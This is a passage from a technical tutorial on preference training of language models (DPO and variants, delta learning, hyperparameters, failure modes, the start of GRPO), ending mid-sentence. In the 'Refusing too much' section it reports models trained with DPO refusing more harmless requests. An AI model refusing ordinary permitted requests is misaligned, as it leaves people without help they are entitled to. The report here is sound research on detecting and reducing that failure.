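| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
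| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the gap caused the increase. Training on such pairs can also push a model too far. This model had started turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs taught it to use more headings but not how many were too many.

A second experiment tested general quality. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on answers to 50,000 prompts, with its own answers as the chosen ones and those of the 3-billion-parameter model as the rejected ones. Its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training on the reversed pairs instead lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The gain is small, but it came from chosen answers that were no better than what the model could already write.

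The researchers then replaced Tulu 3's preference data. They kept its prompts and its SFT model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. They took every chosen answer from a small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family, without using a judge.

| Pairs used for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
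| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu 3's judged pairs | Several, many much stronger | 63.0 |

The last two rows are best read as a tie, since Geng and colleagues report the best of five random seeds and the Tulu 3 team also picked its best run. That is still notable, because generating the data took about 6 per cent of the computation and avoided roughly $10,000 in judging costs. When GPT-4o relabelled the best of these datasets, its labels matched the rule "larger model wins" on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on them gave a score of 62.9. The recipe also matched the original preference data for another model, OLMo 2 7B, scoring 55.0 compared with 54.8 for the original data.

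To measure the effect of the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers, the team trained on data from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Scores after DPO rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when it was well below the trained model's own level. Two datasets made the model worse than it was before training. Both paired the 72-billion-parameter model with another strong model, which had 32 billion parameters in one dataset and 14 billion in the other. The log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell in those runs, and the researchers suspect that training suppressed good answers along with the rejected ones.

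Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the claim for logistic regression, where a model is a vector of weights θ and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true vector θ*. Training a student to prefer the labels of teacher c to those of teacher r moves its weights, on average, in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

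If teacher c is the more accurate teacher, this difference points partly towards θ*, even when the student is better than both teachers. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. If these are random and there are many dimensions, they rarely line up with the student's errors. For a student with 80 per cent accuracy and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent, at least 90 per cent of teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

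Real models' errors are not random, and a larger model can be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.6 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while the 1.5B model scores 71.1. The Tulu model's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after it was trained to prefer the 3B model's answers. Training on Tulu 3's judged pairs instead lowered it to 79.1, so the shared prompts may account for much of the drop.

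### How Olmo 3 used delta learning

Ettinger and colleagues first tried further SFT of their Think model on reasoning written by Qwen 3 32B, but the Think model's performance fell. They then made preference pairs, using Qwen 3 32B's answers as the chosen half and answers from Qwen 3 0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, as the rejected half. DPO on these pairs improved the Think model on many of the benchmarks.

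The team compared this method with an AI judge in tests on the Instruct model. It had updated the judge pipeline from its previous model, OLMo 2, with a newer judge and stronger answering models.

| Preference data | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Updated judge pipeline | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always among the four | 56.3 |
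| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 |
| The last two kinds combined | 60.4 |

Using better models in the pool brought no gain, probably because all the answers had become good. Suppose the judge gives four answers mean ratings of 4.5, 4.25, 3 and 2.25. Tulu 3's rule may reject the second answer, so that the chosen and rejected answers differ by only 0.25, whereas rejecting the worst answer always gives a gap of 2.25. Rejecting the worst answer and guaranteeing weak models in the pool together added two points.

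Combining the two sources raised the average by 2.8 points over the Qwen pairs alone, but about two thirds of that gain came from one reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, which rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The evidence is also not fully independent, since Geng and Ivison both worked on Olmo 3. Olmo 3 supports the hypothesis's claim about large gaps more than its claim about weak chosen answers, because Qwen 3 32B is a strong model.

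### Data with single labels

Some data has no pairs, such as a log in which users marked individual answers as good or bad. Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) can train on these labels directly. As *SLIME* (2026) sets it out, the loss for an answer y is

$$\lambda_D\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))\big) \text{ if } y \text{ is good}, \qquad \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0)) \text{ if } y \text{ is bad}$$

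where ρ is the log ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of y, and z₀ is a reference point that stands in for the missing second answer. Training raises the log ratio of good answers and lowers that of bad ones. The weights λ_D and λ_U correct for imbalance. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, setting λ_D to ten times λ_U gives both groups the same total weight. *KTO* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, found it as good as or better than methods that use pairs. Data that already has reliable pairs contains more information, because both answers respond to the same prompt.

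### Filtering and removing test questions

The Olmo 3 team removed requests the model cannot fulfil, such as those for images, and removed chosen answers that mention another developer's model. They left the rejected answers unfiltered because a mistake in one can add useful contrast. In conversations with several turns, the two answers differ only in the last turn, so the label refers to one reply. For chat data, the team also limited the difference in length between the two answers to 100 tokens to reduce length bias.

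Djuhera and colleagues filtered all five of their datasets by prompt quality and by whether a reward model agreed with the label. Filtering on either signal alone was not enough, but using both produced a mixture that was 30 per cent smaller than Tulu 3's and gave better results.

Test questions can enter the preference data through any public source. The Tulu 3 team, for example, used a version of UltraFeedback without the questions from TruthfulQA, which it used as a benchmark. The Olmo 3 team split each test question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and removed training examples that contained at least half of a question's runs. It ignored stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols, which produce false matches. This method can miss reworded questions.

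### Length normalisation and beta

Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 both use a variant of the DPO loss that divides each log ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, written |y|:

$$-\log \sigma\Big( \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|} \Big)$$

As before, r̂ is the implicit reward, which is beta times the log ratio. Unless each answer's log-ratio is divided by the answer's length in tokens, a long answer can produce a large margin through small changes to many tokens. With this division, the loss no longer follows exactly from the RLHF objective, because the two β log Z(x) terms would be divided by different lengths and would not cancel.

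The ordinary and length-normalised DPO losses use beta on different scales. In the normalised loss, a beta of 5 gives each token's log ratio in a 500-token answer a weight of 0.01, the same as a beta of 0.01 in the ordinary loss. The best settings in *RainbowPO* (2024) were 0.01 without normalisation and 10 with it. Copying a beta of 0.1 from the ordinary loss into the normalised one would barely constrain the policy to stay near the reference model.

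The published evidence for a beta of 5 comes from a small search. The Tulu 3 team used UltraFeedback to train an early SFT model whose average score was 55.7. All but one of the runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

| Loss | Beta | Epochs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
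| Length-normalised | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised, learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

The team concluded that the normalised loss was better than ordinary DPO. However, it tried ordinary DPO only once, for three epochs, and the normalised loss with a beta of 10 did no better under the same conditions. The search does show that a beta of 2 was too small for three epochs and that a beta of 5 works with one epoch.

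### Learning rate, epochs and number of pairs

An epoch is one pass through the data. The runs with a beta of 5 support a single epoch, since two more reduced the score by 3.9 points. A lower learning rate recovered most of those points, which suggests that the problem was the total amount of training. However, one epoch is not always best, since RainbowPO did best on a chat benchmark after three epochs and slightly worse after more.

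Ettinger and colleagues publish these settings, all with the length-normalised loss:

| Setting | 7B Think | 32B Think | 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 150,000 | 200,000 | 260,000 |
| Epochs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Peak learning rate | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size (pairs) | 128 | 128 | 128 |
| Maximum length (tokens) | 16,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

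The learning rate rises during the first tenth of training and then falls linearly. Its peak differs more than tenfold between the two 7-billion-parameter models, so a value from another project is only a starting point. The best value can depend on the data, even for the same model. With one mixture of preference pairs, Tulu 3's 70-billion-parameter model scored 72.7 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 71.2 at 2 × 10⁻⁷. With another mixture, the lower rate scored better, by 74.4 to 71.1.

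Training on more preference pairs can make a model worse. In Olmo 3's tests, scores for chat and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stalled or fell, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs by training on datasets of different sizes, a form of early stopping. Geng and colleagues also usually got slightly better results from a subset of their 264,806 pairs than from all of them.

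A reasonable first search keeps beta at 5, the batch size at 128 and training at one epoch, and varies the learning rate and the number of pairs. DPO on 100,000 pairs takes four to six hours for an 8-billion-parameter model on one node of H100 GPUs, so nine such runs take about two days. Developers also have to decide what to do with answers over the maximum length. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) truncated these answers at the limit in one experiment and dropped any pair that contained one in another. Dropping the pair is safer when the answers differ at the end, as they often do in mathematics.

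### Selecting a checkpoint

The DPO loss cannot show whether the model's own answers have improved, so developers have to generate answers and score them. Ettinger and colleagues ran their benchmark suite on each candidate model and then questioned the best ones by hand. For the Instruct model, they also considered answer length, and accepted lower mathematics scores in return for shorter answers.

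Small differences between checkpoints are often noise. When the team repeated its evaluations, the standard deviation was 1.2 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only 0.25 on a mathematics test. Choosing the best of many runs also inflates that run's score, so some benchmarks should be held out of the selection. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports sweeps of learning rate, beta and batch size, but cautions that its scores are comparable only within a single table because the judges and the evaluation suite changed during development.

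### Checklist for a preference dataset

1. Read a random sample from each source with the labels hidden, and count how often the marked answer is the better one.
2. Score both answers with a reward model that played no part in the labelling, and read the pairs where it disagrees.
3. Measure the quality gap. If strong models wrote both answers, add weaker rejected ones.
4. Compare the chosen answers with the current model's own, and replace any source that is much worse.
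5. Compare the lengths of chosen and rejected answers.
6. Look for rejected answers that repeat text until they hit the length limit. Geng and colleagues found some from their smallest models.
7. Check whether the model behind the chosen answers is worse at anything important, such as refusing harmful requests.
8. Count unique prompts, and search them for test questions.
9. Count the pairs that exceed the maximum length.

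## How DPO goes wrong and how to detect it

A DPO run can damage a model while the loss falls steadily. The chosen answers can become less likely, the model's own answers can grow longer without getting better, and margins can keep growing on pairs whose labels are weak evidence of which answer is better. A policy that cannot represent the true preferences can end up worse than it started.

### Chosen answers that become less likely

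The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it permits likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answers become less probable. This is harmless if the answers that gain probability are just as good. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the displacement catastrophic when those answers are much worse.

They produced it with a single training prompt, which contained a statement and required the model to reply in one token whether it agreed. After a round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly picked prompt, and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens.

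| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Spelling variants of Yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of No, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of No, but also Yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Spelling variants of Yes |
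| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of Sure, but also Maybe, No and Never |

Shifting probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but when the chosen and rejected tokens had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning also gained probability. Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, interference between training examples, answers of several tokens, or the SFT stage. Most of these are ruled out because the effect appeared when training on a single prompt with one-token answers. It also appeared in base models that had skipped SFT.

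### Why similar answers make it worse

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden state, which the network computes from the text so far, and the token's output vector. When answers are one token long, a DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common, and the step raises the score of any token whose output vector points in the remaining direction.

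Suppose output vectors have two components, and the first runs from negative to positive meaning. No is (−1, 1), Never is (−2, 0) and Yes is (1, 1). No minus Never is then (1, 1), which is the vector for Yes. Adding this vector to the hidden state raises the score of Yes by 2, leaves No unchanged and lowers Never by 2. Probabilities of 0.80 for No, 0.15 for Yes and 0.05 for Never become 0.42, 0.58 and 0.004. The loss has improved because No is much further ahead of Never, but the model's most likely answer is now Yes.

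For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score means the two answers are more similar and, according to their analysis, cause more displacement. Computing the score takes one pass over the dataset and no training. To test it, they trained three models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback. The chosen answers' log-probabilities rose in the sets with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the other sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so two answers can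 be worded quite differently and still cause it.

The raw score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, because almost all inner products between hidden states are positive and a longer answer contributes more of them. Developers should filter on the length-corrected score, because filtering on the raw score will favour pairs with long chosen answers.

### Training to refuse, and refusing less

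In their most serious test, Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and when both answers had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. Because the models already refused most unsafe requests, both answers were refusals in more than 70 per cent of the pairs.

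After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Probability moved from refusals to answers that complied. The data rewarded only refusals, so the drop did not come from a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness.

Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Discarding 85 per cent of a general dataset would lose a lot of useful data, but most pairs in this dataset were unusual because both answers did the same thing. Such pairs had the highest scores, and training on them alone also lowered refusal rates. For safety data, a developer can therefore get much of the benefit of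 filtering by pairing refusals with answers that comply.

Displacement is often harmless in general instruction tuning, where DPO regularly improves benchmark scores. Still, it may be why the delta-learning runs that paired two strong Qwen models failed.

### Repairs that act on the loss

The simplest repair adds an SFT loss on the chosen answer. In the refusal experiment this also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO-Positive instead adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. With ρ_w and ρ_l for the two log ratios, its loss is

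$$-\log \sigma\Big( \beta\big( \rho_w - \rho_l - \alpha \max(0, -\rho_w) \big) \Big)$$

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that the original work used values of the weight α from 5 to 500. For a pair whose chosen answer has fallen by 1 in log-probability and whose rejected answer has fallen by 11, ordinary DPO with beta at 0.1 gives a loss of 0.31. With α at 5 the loss is 0.47, and with α at 50 it is 4.0, which pushes training strongly towards restoring the chosen answer's log-probability.

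The penalty disappears once the chosen answer returns to its starting probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) objects that the loss still reaches its minimum whenever the rejected answer's probability is zero and the chosen answer's is not. Rejected answers therefore continue to dominate training, and probability can still move to answers unlike any in the data.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, worked out when a training step lowers the chosen answer. Let s_w and s_l be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and d_w and d_l the weights that the loss puts on raising one and lowering the other. The log-probability of the chosen answer then changes at the rate

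$$d_w \lVert s_w \rVert^2 - d_l \langle s_w, s_l \rangle$$

The first term pushes the chosen answer up. The second is a side effect of pushing the rejected answer down, and it is harmful whenever the two gradients point in similar directions, as they usually do. Write c for the cosine of the angle between them and k for the length of s_l divided by that of s_w. When c is positive, the chosen answer holds or rises while the rejected one holds or falls only if

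$$c\,k \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{k}{c}$$

In DPO the two weights are equal, so their ratio is always 1. If c is 0.8 and k is 1.5, the ratio must be between 1.2 and 1.88 to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. DPO's ratio is below this range, so it makes both answers less likely. DPO-Positive with α at 5 has a ratio of 6 while its penalty is active, which is above the range, so it makes both more likely. The range shrinks to a point as c approaches 1, which also shows why similar answers cause problems.

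Their repair, reward calibration, rescales the two gradients during training so that the ratio equals k, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. Estimating the gradient lengths from the output layer added about 24 minutes to an 11-hour run. With Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average over six benchmarks from 24.3 to 36.4. This mostly shows that the uncalibrated run had failed, since SimPO scored 36.4 without calibration and the whole gain came from three of the six benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B the gain was only 0.5 points, so calibration seems more useful for preventing a bad run than for improving a good one.

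Two other 2026 papers address the similar pairs or the displaced probability directly. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the similar pairs that a filter would discard. The method makes small random changes to the output layer, checks whether each one makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update that avoids the DPO gradient on those pairs. It improved on existing methods across several model families. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty on the answer the reference model gives when it always picks its most likely token, an obvious place for displaced probability to go. This method and DPO-Positive are both abbreviated DPOP, so anyone reading a configuration file needs to check which loss the code computes.

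### Answers that grow too long

Length bias means that a trained model writes much longer answers than the data justify. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) measured it using a 2.8-billion-parameter model and two human-labelled datasets. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of beta gave longer answers.

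DPO makes answers longer partly through extrapolation, as with the bold headings in the delta-learning experiment. The loss also contributes. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. The paper's modified loss reduces the influence of the extra tokens in longer answers, and it shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent while improving scores.

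Park and colleagues put the repair into the objective. They subtract α for every token from the reward and repeat the DPO derivation, which gives

$$-\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|) \big)$$

If α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the extra term is 1. At the start of training, that pair's weight in the gradient is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. Pairs in which the shorter answer won therefore have more influence.

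At the same beta, the length penalty made answers much shorter without a significant change in win rate, as judged by GPT-4. It is fairer to compare runs whose answers are similar in length. Runs with a small beta and the length penalty produced answers about as long as ordinary DPO with beta at 0.5, and their win rates were higher by nearly 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. Raising beta also shortens answers, but it limits useful changes to the model.

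SimPO normalises for length and drops the reference model. In the form given by *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), its loss for a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma \Big)$$

Each answer's reward is now its average log-probability per token, multiplied by beta, and γ is the target margin between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. A 100-token answer with a log-probability of −80 averages −0.8 per token, so it gets a higher reward than a 50-token answer with a log-probability of −50, which averages −1.0, even though the longer answer's total probability is far lower. Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 also divide by length, but they keep the reference model. *SimPO* (2024) reports strong results without exploiting length, and the method saves memory and computation by dropping the reference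 model. However, this leaves SimPO with no term that compares the policy with its starting point.

Judges make length bias easy to miss. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for 13-billion-parameter models, win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of distinct tokens in the answers. A rising win rate therefore needs to be read alongside a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the win rate for answers of equal length.

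### Margins without a limit

When every label for a pair favours the same answer, DPO widens the margin between the two answers without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace this to the log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model. Raising the probability that people prefer an answer from 50 to 60 per cent adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds 2.3. The objective therefore rewards a small gain near certainty far more than a larger gain from an even split.

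Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), maximises the preference probability itself, minus the KL penalty. On that scale the first improvement is worth 0.1 and the second 0.009, and no pair can ever be worth more than 1. The loss becomes a squared error:

$$\Big( \rho_w - \rho_l - \frac{1}{2\beta} \Big)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, the target for the difference between the log ratios is 5. Training multiplies the reference model's odds of the chosen answer by e^5, about 148, and then stops. If the difference overshoots, the gradient reverses. When 80 per cent of the labels on a pair favour one answer, the best difference is 3. A smaller beta still lets the policy move further from the reference model, as the derivation of DPO intended, but the limit now applies even when the labels are unanimous.

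A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model favours the rejected answer by more than 1/(2β), the policy can reach zero loss and still favour that answer. With the settings above, if the reference model favours the rejected answer by 8, the trained policy still favours it by 3.

IPO does not prevent displacement either. Like DPO, it gives equal weight to raising the preferred answer's log-probability and lowering the rejected answer's, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement with it. Song and colleagues show that fixing the difference between two answers' log-probabilities does not fix their total probability, so an IPO policy can meet the target and still move most of its probability to a third answer that never appears in the data.

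### Refusing too much

Safety training can also fail in the opposite direction from the one Razin and colleagues observed. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) applied SFT to base models from eight families, then trained them on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public dataset of safety preference pairs. DPO made the models much harder to attack, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests and lowered the quality of their ordinary answers. IPO kept over-refusal low and quality close to the SFT models', but it improved safety only slightly.

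The difference in data probably explains the opposite results. In the refusal experiment, models that already refused most requests learned from pairs of their own near-identical refusals. The models here were new to refusing and learned from an existing dataset. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell in both cases.

The experiments also show why one safety score is not enough. When Cherednichenko and Klypa lowered beta to 0.01 for Llama-3.1, the quality of the DPO-trained model's output collapsed, and the share of successful attacks was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. Attacks fail against a model that writes nonsense, but that doesn't make it safe in any useful sense. Evaluators need to consider refusals on harmful prompts, refusals on harmless prompts and answer quality together.

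Their own method, Suan, uses separate terms for the two things the DPO margin does at once. One term widens the gap between the answers, and the other penalises any move, up or down, in either answer's log-probability from its value under the reference model. Suan came close to DPO's safety without DPO's loss of quality or extra refusals. Its settings were tuned for this task, while the other methods used the defaults from their original papers, so its lead may be smaller than it looks.

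### A policy that cannot fit the preferences

The failures so far depend on how training runs. The three-answer example from Gopalan and colleagues shows a failure that remains even with unlimited data, correct labels and perfect optimisation. The answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter t and gives them probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It starts at t = 0, where the mean reward is 2.

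With beta at 1, the implicit reward of the first answer exceeds that of the third by t. The true difference is 1, so if almost all the data compares those two answers, training moves t towards 1. The implicit difference is 2t between the first and second answers and −t between the second and third. No single value of t fits all three true differences, so the result depends on which comparison is most common.

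| Most common comparison | True reward difference | Resulting t | Probabilities of the three answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third | 1 | 1 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.85 |
| First and second | −1 | −0.5 | 0.186, 0.506, 0.307 | 2.20 |
| Second and third | 2 | −2 | 0.016, 0.867, 0.117 | 2.75 |

In the first row, the best answer has lost nearly three quarters of its probability and the policy is worse than before training. This happens even though the starting policy has good coverage, giving all three answers equal probability.

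An unrestricted reward model avoids this because it has a separate number for each answer. It can learn the rewards 2, 3 and 1 from any mixture in which enough comparisons connect the answers. Reinforcement learning with those rewards settles at a t of about −1, with a mean reward of 2.42. The policy in the last row of the table has a higher mean reward, but it is so far from the reference model that its total after the penalty is lower, at 2.09 against 2.15.

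AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives DPO some of the reward model's flexibility. It adds an adjustable number δ to the implicit reward of every answer in the training data and learns these numbers along with the policy. A penalty restricts the numbers to patterns that would not change the RLHF solution for small movements away from the reference model, which keeps them from learning what the policy should learn. The developer discards them after training.

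In the three-answer case, the first two answers must share a δ. Setting δ to 2.5, 2.5 and 1, with t at −0.5, reproduces all three true differences exactly. The policy then ends at t = −0.5 whichever comparison is most common, and the mean reward rises to 2.20. The policy moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance to the RLHF solution, because the method relies on an approximation that is accurate only for a large beta.

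Training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, from 25.4 to 39.3 per cent. Training on the same data raised it to 27.1 with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 32.6 with DPO-Positive. The comparison did not include RLHF with a reward model, so it does not show whether AuxDPO did better because it came closer to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO's two free parameters per preference pair could also have helped by reducing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

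The toy case proves that DPO can lower the mean reward even under ideal conditions, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Its single parameter cannot make the first answer more likely without making the second less likely, whereas a model with billions of parameters has far more ways to change one answer and leave another alone. A practical test is to train twice on the same pairs, sampling one type of comparison more heavily in the second run. If the model's held-out scores change sharply, the mixture of comparisons needs as much care as the labels.

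### What to log during a run

Many training scripts report the margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin. *ECHO* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly these metrics can mislead. The team trained Llama-2-7B to rank four possible answers about driving situations, using a loss on average log-probability per token. The model put the best answer first on 99.5 per cent of 600 unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless token "textt" in almost every sample. Fourteen of 17 base models collapsed in a similar way.

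The collapse came from a shift in the hidden states that was nearly the same for every prompt and for both chosen and rejected answers. In the runs measured, the shift lowered both scores by 15 to 65 per token but changed the difference between them by less than 3, so it had little effect on the loss. Ordinary DPO developed the shift too, but did not collapse even with three times the usual training. DPO sums log ratios over tokens, so a small difference at each token is enough to make the loss low, whereas a loss on per-token averages stays high until the average difference is large. SimPO did collapse with three times the training when Li and colleagues updated all the weights of two base models. Adding a reference model to the per-token loss did not prevent the collapse, which is a reason for caution with length-normalised DPO when beta is small or training is long.

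| Quantity to log | Warning sign | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers, as two separate curves | The chosen curve drops below its starting value | Read samples to see what has gained; remove similar pairs or try DPO-Positive |
| Length of newly sampled answers, and the share that reach the limit | Answers longer than both the SFT model's and the chosen ones | Use a length penalty and length-controlled win rates |
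| Spread of margins on training and held-out pairs | Training margins keep growing while held-out ones stall | Stop earlier, collect more labels per pair, or try IPO |
| Held-out task scores, with refusals on harmful and harmless prompts | Scores fall while preference accuracy rises | Return to an earlier checkpoint |
| Most common tokens in the samples | One token or word takes over | Stop the run |

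A falling chosen curve is a reason to look at samples but not in itself a reason to stop, because the probability may have moved to equally good answers. The decision to stop should depend on the quality of the samples. Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that the better a run ranked held-out answers, the less often two public reward models preferred its samples to the base model's. Samples should be checked during training as well as at the end, because when Li and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-2-7B, the collapse had happened by step 250 of 504.

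## How reinforcement learning gets a signal from prompts the model sometimes fails

Reinforcement learning with a verifier, usually done with GRPO, produces comparisons during training, whereas DPO learns from comparisons prepared beforehand. The policy attempts the same prompt several times, the verifier marks each attempt, and the update makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. A prompt provides a signal only if the attempts include at least one success and one failure, so the useful prompts are those the model sometimes fails.

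### One step of GRPO

PPO compares each rollout with the estimate of a value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing that network. It is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a reward. GRPO instead compares each rollout with the average for its own prompt:

1. For each prompt x in a batch, sample a group of G rollouts, y₁ to y_G, from the current policy. Call this version of the policy π_old.
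2. Run the verifier on every rollout to get the rewards R₁ to R_G, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage A_i.
4. Give every token in rollout i the advantage A_i, and adjust the weights to increase the objective

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} J_i(\theta), \qquad J_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big( \min\big(u_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(u_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta K_{i,t} \Big)$$

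Here J_i is the contribution of rollout i, |y_i| is the number of tokens in that rollout, and u is the probability ratio for its t-th token:

$$u_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. K is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model at that token, and β sets its weight.

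Suppose a token has probability 0.30 under π_old and ε is 0.2. If the token belongs to a correct rollout, the objective stops rewarding increases once its probability reaches 0.36. If it belongs to a wrong rollout, the objective stops rewarding decreases once its probability falls to 0.24. If an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so a later update can still correct it.

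The ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch of rollouts, so clipping only matters if the trainer makes several updates on the same batch. The DeepSeekMath team made one update per batch, while *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, makes 16. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) argues that clipping matters much more in GRPO than the correction the ratio provides.

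DeepSeekMath sampled 64 rollouts per question, set the KL coefficient β to 0.04 and took its rewards from a reward model. A verifier can replace the reward model without changing the other steps.

### When all the rewards are equal

If all eight rollouts fail, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and every advantage is again 0. Either way the prompt contributes nothing to the policy's improvement. For a prompt with pass rate p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

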